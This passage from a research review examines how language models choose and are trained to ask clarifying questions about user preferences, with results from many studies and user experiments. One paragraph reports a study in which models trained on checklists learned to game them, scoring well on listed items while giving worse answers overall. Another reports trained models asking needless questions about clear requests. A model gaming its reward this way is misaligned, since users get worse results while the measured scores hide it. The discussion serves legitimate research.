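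Calculating the value of information instead would not help, just as it did not help the host who never considered allergies. Updating the probabilities more carefully would not help either, because the new probability of each possibility is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it fits the answer, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero.

The same thing can happen with the ambiguous programming task. If every program the model writes keeps one copy of each repeated number, they all return 4, 3, 5, so the test that would reveal the ambiguity scores zero.

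More samples help only if the model sometimes generates diners who don't fit its assumption. If each generated diner has a 5 percent chance of wanting a lively place, a sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of including none who do, and a sample of five has a 77 percent chance. When exactly one of the 20 wants a lively place, the question about noise scores 0.29 bits, far less than the question about diet.

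Asking for variety can make a small sample more useful. Kobalczyk and colleagues scored 330 questions about animals using model-written lists of different lengths. Asking the model for a diverse and representative list raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30. A model can easily vary the animals when told to, but it is less clear that the same instruction would make it vary an assumption it hasn't identified.

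The methods differ in how much they are exposed to this problem:

| Method | What the researchers supply | What the language model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Ten products with descriptions | Questions |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | The request or the rules of the game | Possible solutions and questions |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The request and, in one version, other users' preferences | Possible intentions and questions |
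| Bose and colleagues | 15 attributes and other users' complete profiles | Nothing |
| Merker and colleagues | A list of attributes and demonstrations | Which attributes are irrelevant |

Researchers supplied the attributes for CAPE, the robot, and the web assistant built by Wang and colleagues. Their results are therefore evidence about choosing attributes from a list, not about creating the list.

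Even with a list of products, the calculation can miss preferences that matter. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer answered no to any question about a feature that wasn't in the product description. If none of the ten phone case descriptions covered grip, a question about whether the case was easy to grip would get ten predicted noes and score zero, although many customers care about this.

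When Bose and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning without a list, its questions were generic. Its first question in every conversation they evaluated was how the user would like information presented. One simulated user, a violin maker with a medical question, wanted the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and wanted to take in the explanation at his own pace. The model's questions to him covered detail, examples, terminology, ways of learning and organisation, but did not mention either preference.

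These calculations will tend to undervalue an obvious remedy, which is to ask the user whether anything else matters. The system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, simulates each reply from one of the intentions the model has already proposed. If none of them includes noise, no simulated user will mention it, so the question looks least useful when all the guesses share a mistake. A real user might still mention noise, and the system can then include it because the model revises its guesses after each reply.

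The system in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) has an explicit way to add attributes. It first spends at least two turns proposing attributes and asking about them. It then uses expected information gain to choose between kinds of question, such as a comparison of two options or of two attributes. Meanwhile, it keeps looking for attributes it has missed and returns to the first stage if it finds one. When the user writes a free-form comment, Claude Opus 4.7 compares it with every attribute on the list and flags ideas that match none of them.

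In tests with simulated investors, GUIDE recommended better portfolios in the first few turns than OPEN or language models alone, although mixing different kinds of question made its later recommendations less stable. GUIDE accepts a new attribute only if it corresponds to something in the data about the available options, such as a portfolio's fees or volatility, which keeps out attributes that could not affect the recommendation. But a restaurant chatbot built the same way could not add noise level as an attribute unless its restaurant data included some measure of noise, even if the user had just complained about having to shout.

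## Can models be trained to ask about what matters?

The methods in the last section make their calculations during the conversation and leave the language model unchanged. Training changes the model beforehand so that it writes better questions without a separate program to choose them. Researchers first have to define what counts as a good question, usually by giving each question or conversation a score, called a reward. The model learns to ask about whatever earns the reward, so the reward determines which preferences its questions cover.

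### Rewarding informative questions

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used a guessing game with eight possible answers, such as four birds and four fruits. Llama 2 7B, a small and long outdated model, wrote questions until one split the remaining candidates in half. The researchers made 55,000 pairs by matching these questions with ones that gave less than 0.8 bits of information. They then trained the model on the pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which makes a model more likely to write the better text in each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

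| Test | Games won | Questions per game won | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new items from familiar categories | 57% → 69% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| 8 items from new categories | 51% → 61% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71% → 72% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| 16 new items from familiar categories | 44% → 51% | 9.5 → 6.3 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| 29 varied items | 17% → 31% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

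The questions became more informative even for celebrities, who were not in the training data. With 29 items, the model won more games although its questions were slightly less informative. The win percentages match an increase from five to nine wins in 29 games, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Training the model only on good questions, without bad ones for contrast, improved its questions, but it won fewer games (47 percent in the first test, down from 57). As in Battleship and the city game, the model only had to divide a set of possible answers that someone else had defined.

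### Rewarding questions that lead to the ideal answer

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, rewarded questions for their effect on the final answer. They took 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and had GPT-4 invent 110 people who might make them. Training then worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and the description of a person, and writes an ideal answer for that person.
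2. Mistral 7B, which sees only the request, has ten conversations with a simulated user, asking up to three questions in each.
3. A program calculates how likely the untrained model would be to write the ideal answer after each conversation, and keeps the best of the ten.
4. The researchers train the model on the questions in the best conversations and on its own final answers, then repeat the process.

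After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's 72 percent of the time in a test with new people and new requests of the same kind. The rate fell to 65 and 62 percent when other language models simulated the user.

However, most of this gain may not have come from better questions. Andukuri and colleagues also had the untrained model write both answers, one using replies to the trained model's questions and the other using replies to its own. The answers based on the trained model's questions won only 57 percent of comparisons after two rounds and 50 percent, no better than chance, after three. The trained model had apparently learned to use the replies better, and its questions did little to help a model without that training.

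The reward can also favour questions about incidental details. One of the invented people is Zara, an astrophysicist who likes sailing and receives mysterious letters. Her ideal answer about job interviews mentions the sailing and the letters, although neither has much to do with preparing for an interview. A question about her hobbies would make that answer more likely, so it could earn a reward.

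In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) tried to reduce irrelevant questions. STaR-GATE learns only from the best conversation for each request, while TO-GATE also learns from the worst, using the same kind of paired training as the guessing game. TO-GATE beat the untrained model in 83.15 percent of comparisons, while STaR-GATE did so in 73.83 percent. The reported 9.32 percent improvement is the difference between these rates in percentage points.

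GPT-4 judged these answers too, and its verdict depended on the order in which it read them. STaR-GATE won 82 percent of comparisons in one order and 66 percent in the other, so Dou and Liu averaged the two. Removing the part of TO-GATE that trains the questions lowered its win rate by 5.65 points, compared with 2.12 for the part that trains the final answer. This suggests that the questions contributed more, but the researchers did not count irrelevant questions. They measured question quality by how likely the ideal answer became, so a question about sailing could still score well. The test requests were again the same kind as the training requests.

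Both methods reward whole conversations, so a useless question can earn credit because the next one was good. Such a reward gives little guidance on what to ask each person, which may be why the reinforcement-learning model that CAPE beat asked everyone the same questions on mathematics problems. More recent methods score each question separately. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar reward. Both rewards still require a right answer known in advance, which is easier to provide for a factual question than for a matter of taste.

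### Training a model to rebuild a profile

Montazeralghaem and colleagues started with profiles of people's tastes in films, which a language model had written from their ratings. One person liked action and comedy, silly humour and films by Steven Spielberg, and had little interest in animated musical dramas. Another model, Gemini 2.0, ordered the preferences in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question about each one. The researchers then deleted the preferences one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty.

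This produced a series of incomplete profiles, each paired with the question that would restore the next missing piece. The researchers trained Gemma 7B to write that question from the incomplete profile. In the test, the model started with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions.

The rebuilt profiles became much closer to the originals. ROUGE scores rose from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU scores from 0.28 to 0.49; both measure how many words and phrases two texts share. The untrained model could also ask up to ten questions, so the gain probably came from asking about things that were in the profile. But these measures treat all preferences alike, including those that wouldn't change which film to recommend. The researchers tested the method only on films.

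The trained model usually asked about genre and decade first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects. It learned this order from the training data, so the result does not show that going from general to specific works best. The order makes sense if the user may stop answering early, but a specific preference can still decide the choice. For example, someone who cannot stand graphic violence may care more about that than about a film's decade.

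### Rewarding questions about listed details

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and medical questions with details removed. A list of the missing details determined the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the listed details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
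| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

They compared the trained model with several others on AskBench:

| Model or method | Correct answers | Obtained every listed detail | Asked an unnecessary question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Instructions to ask as an expert would | 49% | 50% | 2% |
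| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on example conversations | 43% | 58% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with the reward | 62% | 68% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 0% |

Instructions alone produced more than half of the gain in coverage, and the reward increased coverage further. Training also helped on subjects not in the training data. On graduate-level science questions, the share of conversations in which the model obtained every detail rose from 15 to 84 percent.

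The gain in correct answers is harder to attribute to the clarifying questions, because the trained model also got better at exam questions with nothing missing. Its average accuracy on the four original tests rose from 56 to 74 percent, and its accuracy on one medical test rose from 65 to 94 percent. Much of the improvement on AskBench may therefore come from answering exam questions better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57 percent right while seldom obtaining every detail, so a strong model can often answer correctly without some of the details on the list.

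Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5 percent of the time. That figure probably represents five requests out of eight, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### More questions or better ones?

A model can find more missing details by asking more often or by asking better questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* measured the two separately. The researchers took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them.

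During training, a stronger model that could see the missing details proposed several questions at each point in a conversation. The reward for each question combined the number of details it revealed with how well the conversations that followed from it turned out. The researchers used these scores to train Qwen3.5-27B:

| Version | Asked about vague requests | Details found per question | Asked about complete requests |
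|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 0.37 | 2% |
| Instructions encouraging questions | 47% | 0.38 | 43% |
| Trained on the best conversations | 86% | 0.80 | 6% |
| Trained with the reward for each question | 91% | 0.87 | 5% |

Instructions made the model ask more often, whether or not anything was missing, but its questions were no more productive. Training more than doubled the number of details found per question and taught the model not to ask questions when a request was complete, in most cases. The untrained model's 0.37 comes from only about five requests, so the second row is a better baseline.

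Only part of the improvement in the final answers came from better questions. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for including the details the user wanted without adding unsupported ones. Training raised this score from 0.38 to 0.67 on vague requests. It also raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the trained model rarely asked anything, so the model had also learned to follow details it already had.

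Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. It asked for clarification on 16 percent of ambiguous factual questions, up from 1 percent. In a test that involved making bookings, its success rate rose from 11 to 25 percent.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between 1 and 15 details from a description of a photograph and let the model ask as many questions as there were missing details. They rewarded the model for the share of those details that appeared in its final description. Training raised this share from 28 to 78 percent for Qwen3-8B.

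When the model could not ask anything, the share was 15 percent before training and 14 percent after, so the training had not simply taught it to guess what photographs usually contain. The training may still have taught it to use replies better, which this comparison can't show because the model received none.

The trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, so it could ask more in the same number of questions. In tests where the model could choose when to stop, its advantage was 45 to 58 points, but this fell to 6 to 17 points after M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, replies and final descriptions. That adjustment probably removed some of the real benefit, because a well-aimed question gets a longer reply than one the user cannot answer.

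It was harder to train the models when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, the trained models usually asked fewer, and the share of missing details they found fell by 7 to 13 points. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a target image more closely while asking fewer questions, so the training helped real users as well as simulated ones.

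### Rewarding questions that help with the task

The rewards described so far either treat all missing details as equally important or depend on an ideal answer that may include trivial ones. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure which information helps an AI agent fix software. They drew up six categories of missing information, such as error messages and software versions, from expert notes on 112 vague problem reports. They hid information from one to three of these categories in each of 700 reports. The agent fixed 23.7 percent of the problems when this information was hidden, compared with 43.8 percent when it had the full reports.

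To divide this effect among the categories, they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time with neither an error message nor a version number, 40 percent with only the error message, 30 percent with only the version number, and 44 percent with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. The version number adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points.

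Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the values with a statistical model that predicted success from the categories present. Error information had the highest weight, 0.34 out of a total of 1, followed by implementation details at 0.18. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. The weights also reflect how strongly a category affected the prediction in either direction, so they are only a rough measure of how much it helped.

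The researchers argue that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but their evidence is inconsistent. The paper's text lists expected behaviour as the most common omission, missing from 65 percent of vague reports, while a table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most important one, which contradicts their claim.

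They used the weights to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes all its questions before the agent starts work. The reward has four equal parts. Questions should ask for information missing from the report, be specific to the problem, be answerable by the user, and concern a highly weighted category. A set of questions that does badly on an earlier part gets no credit for the later ones.

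The test covered 250 reports, with the same agent doing the repairs each time:

| Who wrote the questions | Problems fixed | Questions | Questions with an available answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead is a difference of three problems, which is too few to call it better. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5. A separate agent used the replies to CLARITI's questions, so CLARITI's success cannot come from having learned to use replies better.

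CLARITI's performance also did not come from getting more answers. The full report answered about one of CLARITI's three questions, compared with about two of GPT-5's five. Error information accounted for 26 percent of CLARITI's questions and 10 percent of GPT-5's, so better-targeted questions are a plausible explanation. But CLARITI asked less often than GPT-5 about implementation details, the category with the second-highest weight, so its questions followed the weights only loosely.

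Without the reward for important categories, the success rate fell to 32.0 percent, and without the reward for answerable questions, it fell to 24.4 percent. These versions also asked fewer questions, 2.2 and 2.5 on average, which may explain part of the drop. An earlier version of CLARITI, trained only on examples, had a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the final one, but it averaged 1.5 questions and fixed 24.2 percent of problems. Asking answerable questions is evidently not enough if the model asks too few of them or asks about the wrong things.

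CLARITI was trained and tested on reports from different software projects, so it had not simply memorised the projects. But the six categories are specific to software, as the five-item checklist was to database queries. A restaurant chatbot would need its own categories, and someone would have to measure how much each one affects diners' satisfaction.

### When the list leaves something out

In all of these methods, something stands in for what the user wants, such as a list, a profile or an ideal answer. A question about a preference that it leaves out usually earns nothing, and sometimes costs the model points:

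| Method | What happens to a question about an unlisted preference |
|---|---|
| STaR-GATE and TO-GATE | It earns credit only if it makes the ideal answer likelier |
| Film profiles | It does not appear in the training data |
| AskBench training | It loses 0.8 points |
| Image descriptions | It uses up a turn without finding a listed detail |
| CLARITI | It counts as unanswerable |

Suppose a developer used the AskBench reward for restaurant requests, with a list that included diet and price but not noise. A question about diet would earn 0.8 points and one about noise would lose 0.8. If the model had sometimes asked about noise before, training would teach it to stop. Scoring such a question at zero in a calculation is the same mistake, but it affects one conversation, while training would affect every later user. The developer might not notice, because coverage measured against the same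 list would rise.

Research on training with checklists suggests that this risk is real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to satisfy a checklist that left out some important faults in answers. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained models' answers, but judges who compared the answers as a whole preferred those of the untrained models. In the closest case, the trained model won 37.6 percent of the overall comparisons. Checking each item more strictly reduced the problem but could not catch faults that the checklist left out. The experiments tested ordinary answers, so the effect on clarifying questions could be larger or smaller.

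Training can discourage the model from asking whether anything else matters, as can the calculations in the last section. The simulated users in AskBench and the image study reveal only what the model specifically asks for, so this question gets no useful reply. Under the AskBench reward, the model would probably also lose 0.8 points for asking it, because the question does not explicitly ask about any listed detail. Developers could avoid this by training with some simulated users who volunteer a preference when asked an open question, and by not penalising the model for asking one.

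## What do the questions do to the people who answer them?

The simulated users in most tests and training methods have a preference on every attribute and report it accurately when asked. But some real people withhold facts they know, as the operators in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks did. Others have not formed a preference yet, or describe theirs ambiguously. Answering questions can also change how carefully people check the result.

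### Preferences that people have not formed yet

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone asking a chatbot for hiking boots. A beginner can state a size and a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where it is safe to walk. If the chatbot asks how deep the lugs should be, the question would count towards coverage because lug depth is a distinguishing attribute. But the beginner can only reply "I don't know", which rules out none of the candidate preferences. A calculation of expected information gain would also overrate the question if it assumed that every possible user would give a definite answer.

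CoPref, a model of a user, divides features into three kinds, following a distinction from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation for a *credence* feature, such as viscose or lyocell fabric. Simply asking a simulated user about an experience or credence feature achieves nothing.

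To check this model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer each question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. After seeing examples, they stated a preference in 85 percent of cases, and after an explanation in 75 percent. People differed in which features they found easy, and only gender was a search feature for everyone. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it does not show whether these new preferences were stable or would have changed what anyone bought.

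The researchers then built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated users for each of three kinds of product. Each user has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but starts out aware of only a few of their preferences. The model has up to five turns to talk with the user, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed by then. The table shows how often they picked the target:

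| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

The stronger models had more trouble learning users' preferences than searching for items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but only 28 percent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 percent when users could answer any question, and 28 percent when users needed examples or explanations to answer questions about some features. It asked a median of nine questions per conversation, but a fifth of its questions only confirmed something the user had already said.

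The models' instructions summarized the three kinds of feature, yet none of the models offered explanations, so no user formed a preference about a credence feature. The models did show examples, but often described only the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences formed rose from 44 to 61 percent, and users picked the target 46 percent of the time instead of 36. The model still chose the questions, so better examples can make up for some of what questions fail to bring out.

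The benchmark probably exaggerates how much explanation people need. It counts a feature as a credence feature if the person seldom chose it in past purchases or if it is rare in the catalogue. The author's name is therefore a credence feature for all 100 book users, although most readers could say whether they had a favourite author. Newer models have also replaced all five models it tested.

In creative work, even someone who knows the subject may not know what they want until they see it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something restrained but personal. The study's simulated users start with broad wishes and discover narrower ones when the model suggests them. For example, a user who wants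 an animal in a poem cannot answer "What kind?" but may recognise that they want a pet when the model proposes one.

Instructions to help users discover what they wanted had opposite effects on two small models. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and the share of wishes discovered in creative writing rose from 35 to 39 percent. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions that users could not answer, and the share fell on all three kinds of task, for example from 46 to 40 percent in drawing. This is consistent with the success of open-ended questions with news readers, who already had interests they could describe.

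Kim and colleagues also trained models to make such suggestions and tested one of them with 75 people. Of those who used the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the original model with special instructions. If the groups were equal, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the ratings are weak evidence that the training helped.

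### Words that can mean several things

A person may have a preference but express it in words that the system could interpret in several ways. *Let Me Clarify* examines *soft attributes*, subjective qualities such as the originality of an essay. By "original", one teacher may mean that the essay has new ideas, and another that it has an unusual style.

In a first study for *Let Me Clarify*, 62 people interpreted descriptions of essays and rated how open to interpretation each description was. Descriptions with higher ratings also drew more distinct interpretations. Participants then read prepared dialogues in which someone clarified a description. Steady clarification lowered the ratings by 1.94 points on a five-point scale, but introducing a new aspect partway through raised them by 0.73 points.

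The researchers built a system, AttriFy, that estimates how open a description is to interpretation by having a language model write ten interpretations and measuring how much they differ. If they differ a lot, AttriFy asks a clarifying question. Once the description is specific enough, it writes a short program that scores every essay on the attribute. Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that wrote a scoring program at every step. They felt able to express what they meant with both, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant.

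During the AttriFy conversations, the estimate rose after 46 percent of follow-up answers and fell after 48 percent. One participant began with "strong reasoning", then added requirements for evidence, reliable sources and how the essay should combine its findings. The estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. The participant had explained more of what mattered, but each requirement also raised new questions about how to measure it.

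Clarification made the resulting attributes less repetitive. Participants accepted an average of 0.8 near-duplicates each with AttriFy and 2.1 with the chatbot, although they also accepted fewer attributes overall with AttriFy. It is less clear whether the attributes measured what people meant. Participants accepted about nine in ten proposals from either system, but in a later check, 38 percent of the scoring programs gave more than half of the essays a zero. Some of the qualities may be that rare, but most of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, which are a crude way to measure something like originality.

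AttriFy also asked some people about minor matters. One participant complained that it kept asking whether they preferred ambiguity or a tidy ending, which did not interest them.

A chatbot might learn more by asking whether someone wants three sentences or a page than by asking how much they value thoroughness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with how they rate those responses. Their priorities among abstract attributes revealed little about how much weight they gave to length, while their concrete requests revealed more. Whether concrete questions work better still needs testing against people's later choices.

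### Less checking after the questions

A question can have a side effect even when it gets a clear and accurate answer. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people worked through everyday decisions such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a written requirement and a preference left open to the participant. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

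Half of the participants first answered two questions, which covered the preferences in two of the three parts. The assistant followed their answers and picked an option at random for the third part. The other participants answered no questions, and the assistant picked all three options at random. Everyone saw three answers, one for each decision. One answer met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

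People who had answered clarifying questions read each answer for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 60 percent of answers unchanged, compared with 46 percent. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct answers (from 61 to 76 percent) and faulty ones (from 39 to 52 percent), so the questions made people more accepting but no better at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

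The effect on faulty answers depended on where the mistake was:

| What participants did with a faulty answer | No questions | Mistake in a part they were asked about | Mistake in the part they were not asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 23% | 37% |

Participants who answered questions caught mistakes in the part they were not asked about about as often as people who had answered none. They still failed to name most of those mistakes, even though the requirements were on the screen. The false assurance was mostly confined to the parts they had discussed. This suggests that a user whose chatbot asks about diet but not noise would be about as alert to noise as a user who was asked nothing.

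These mistakes were violations of written requirements, so they are only indirect evidence about missing preferences. Requests for changes based on personal taste are a more direct measure. Participants made them for 19 percent of answers when the assistant had guessed all three preferences, and for 11 percent when it had guessed one. Some of this drop is probably a real benefit of asking. But both figures are low for random guesses, and the study cannot show whether participants didn't mind the guesses or didn't notice them.

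The study also cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of reading a paragraph that suited the participant's choice. Either could explain why participants looked less closely at the parts they had discussed. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check the answers. As with the news readers, high ratings given right after the questions are a poor measure of how well the questions worked.

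Questions may also change which option people choose. Shoppers can give an attribute more weight just because a recommendation program includes it. *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire* reports an experiment with a program that asked people about product attributes and ranked the products by their answers. Using it made people less satisfied with their choices in the long term. The evidence supported the researchers' explanation that such programs lead people to give too much weight to practical attributes and too little to pleasurable ones. If the same happens with chatbots, a diner who answers questions about price and distance may care less about atmosphere than they would have without the questions.

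### Who pays when the system guesses

The model by Park and colleagues, with its two groups of opposite tastes, can put a number on what wrong guesses cost each group. A user's score is

U = n − k − B

where n is the number of preferences, k the number of questions and B the number of wrong guesses. Each question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 90 percent of users belong to the majority, and each person differs from their own group on any given preference with a probability of 20 percent. If the system asks nothing, it gives everyone the majority's typical preferences. One question would not change this, because a reply typical of the minority is still more likely to come from an unusual member of the much larger majority. After two such replies, the system should switch to the minority's preferences. These are the average scores:

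| | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Two questions | 6.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Asking two questions more than doubles the minority's score, but a developer who looked only at the average score would ask none. The minority would then have no chance to state its preferences and would get the wrong result on eight out of ten.

The conclusion depends on how much effort it takes to answer a question. If each question lowered the score by 0.3 points instead of a full point, the same two questions would raise the average from 7.40 to 7.45 and the minority's score from 2.0 to 6.1. Everyone answers the questions, but most of the benefit goes to people with uncommon tastes.

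Park and colleagues also considered developers who care more about the worst-off users. They replaced the average score with a measure of welfare,

W = E[Σ U^(1 − γ)] ÷ (1 − γ)

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all users. With γ = 0, this is equivalent to maximizing the average. A larger γ gives more weight to users with low scores. It also changes how the system should guess, because mixing the typical preferences of both groups can be better than following one group completely.

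One test of the idea used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. Each question revealed whether a person liked one kind and carried a penalty of 0.3 points. The best number of questions was four for the average user, nine with γ = 5, and all ten with γ = 10. The task was to learn all ten preferences rather than to recommend a meal, so some of those questions would matter little in a restaurant.

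Caring more about fairness does not always mean asking more questions. When each question takes a full point off a user's score, asking about everything leaves every user with a score of zero. In that version of the model, the best number of questions can rise at first as γ increases, then fall back to zero. The fairness argument for asking more is therefore strongest when questions are easy to answer. It is weaker for someone who would first need to learn about lug depth. The model leaves such people out because it assumes users know their own preferences.

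### Fewer questions or more

The most direct evidence for asking less comes from *Ask Less, Ask Better*, by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026). They tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if a language model judged it hard to read and up to another if the model judged it not worth asking. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time.

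Limiting the models to between one and three questions cut the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent, while the models kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score. Those last percentages can overstate how much of the benefit of asking remained, because the task score includes points a model could have scored without asking anything. The average score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. If models that asked nothing had scored 40, for example, the limits would have removed half of the benefit of asking. The average can also hide larger losses for some users, since a limit on questions probably does most harm to those whose preferences are hard to guess.

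Choosing questions more carefully saved effort with a smaller drop in score. Zhang and colleagues had the models check each proposed question against a record of what the user had said and what the models could look up themselves. This reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13 percent and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. Models that asked more often did not necessarily gain more from their questions.

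Answering a couple of questions may not be much of a burden. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who answered questions rated them close to 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort. But two researchers had screened those questions, and each question offered two clear options with their advantages and drawbacks.

Some people want more questions for reasons that have little to do with stating preferences. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), one participant wanted more because he could not tell whether the system was really searching the internet. He wanted more questions for research and for tasks involving personal data, but fewer when he wanted the system to decide for him. Another participant found it reassuring to see what the system was asking, although she responded to only about half of its prompts. These comments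 from individuals show that people's wishes vary, but not how common each wish is.

Reassurance also calls for caution, because the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who felt better understood checked less. The researchers suggest showing users which parts of an answer reflect their replies, which requirements the system has checked, and which parts rest on assumptions. A restaurant chatbot could say that it had assumed a quiet room, so the user could object without answering another question. The researchers have not tested this, and they warn that simply marking a topic as covered could make people check it even less.
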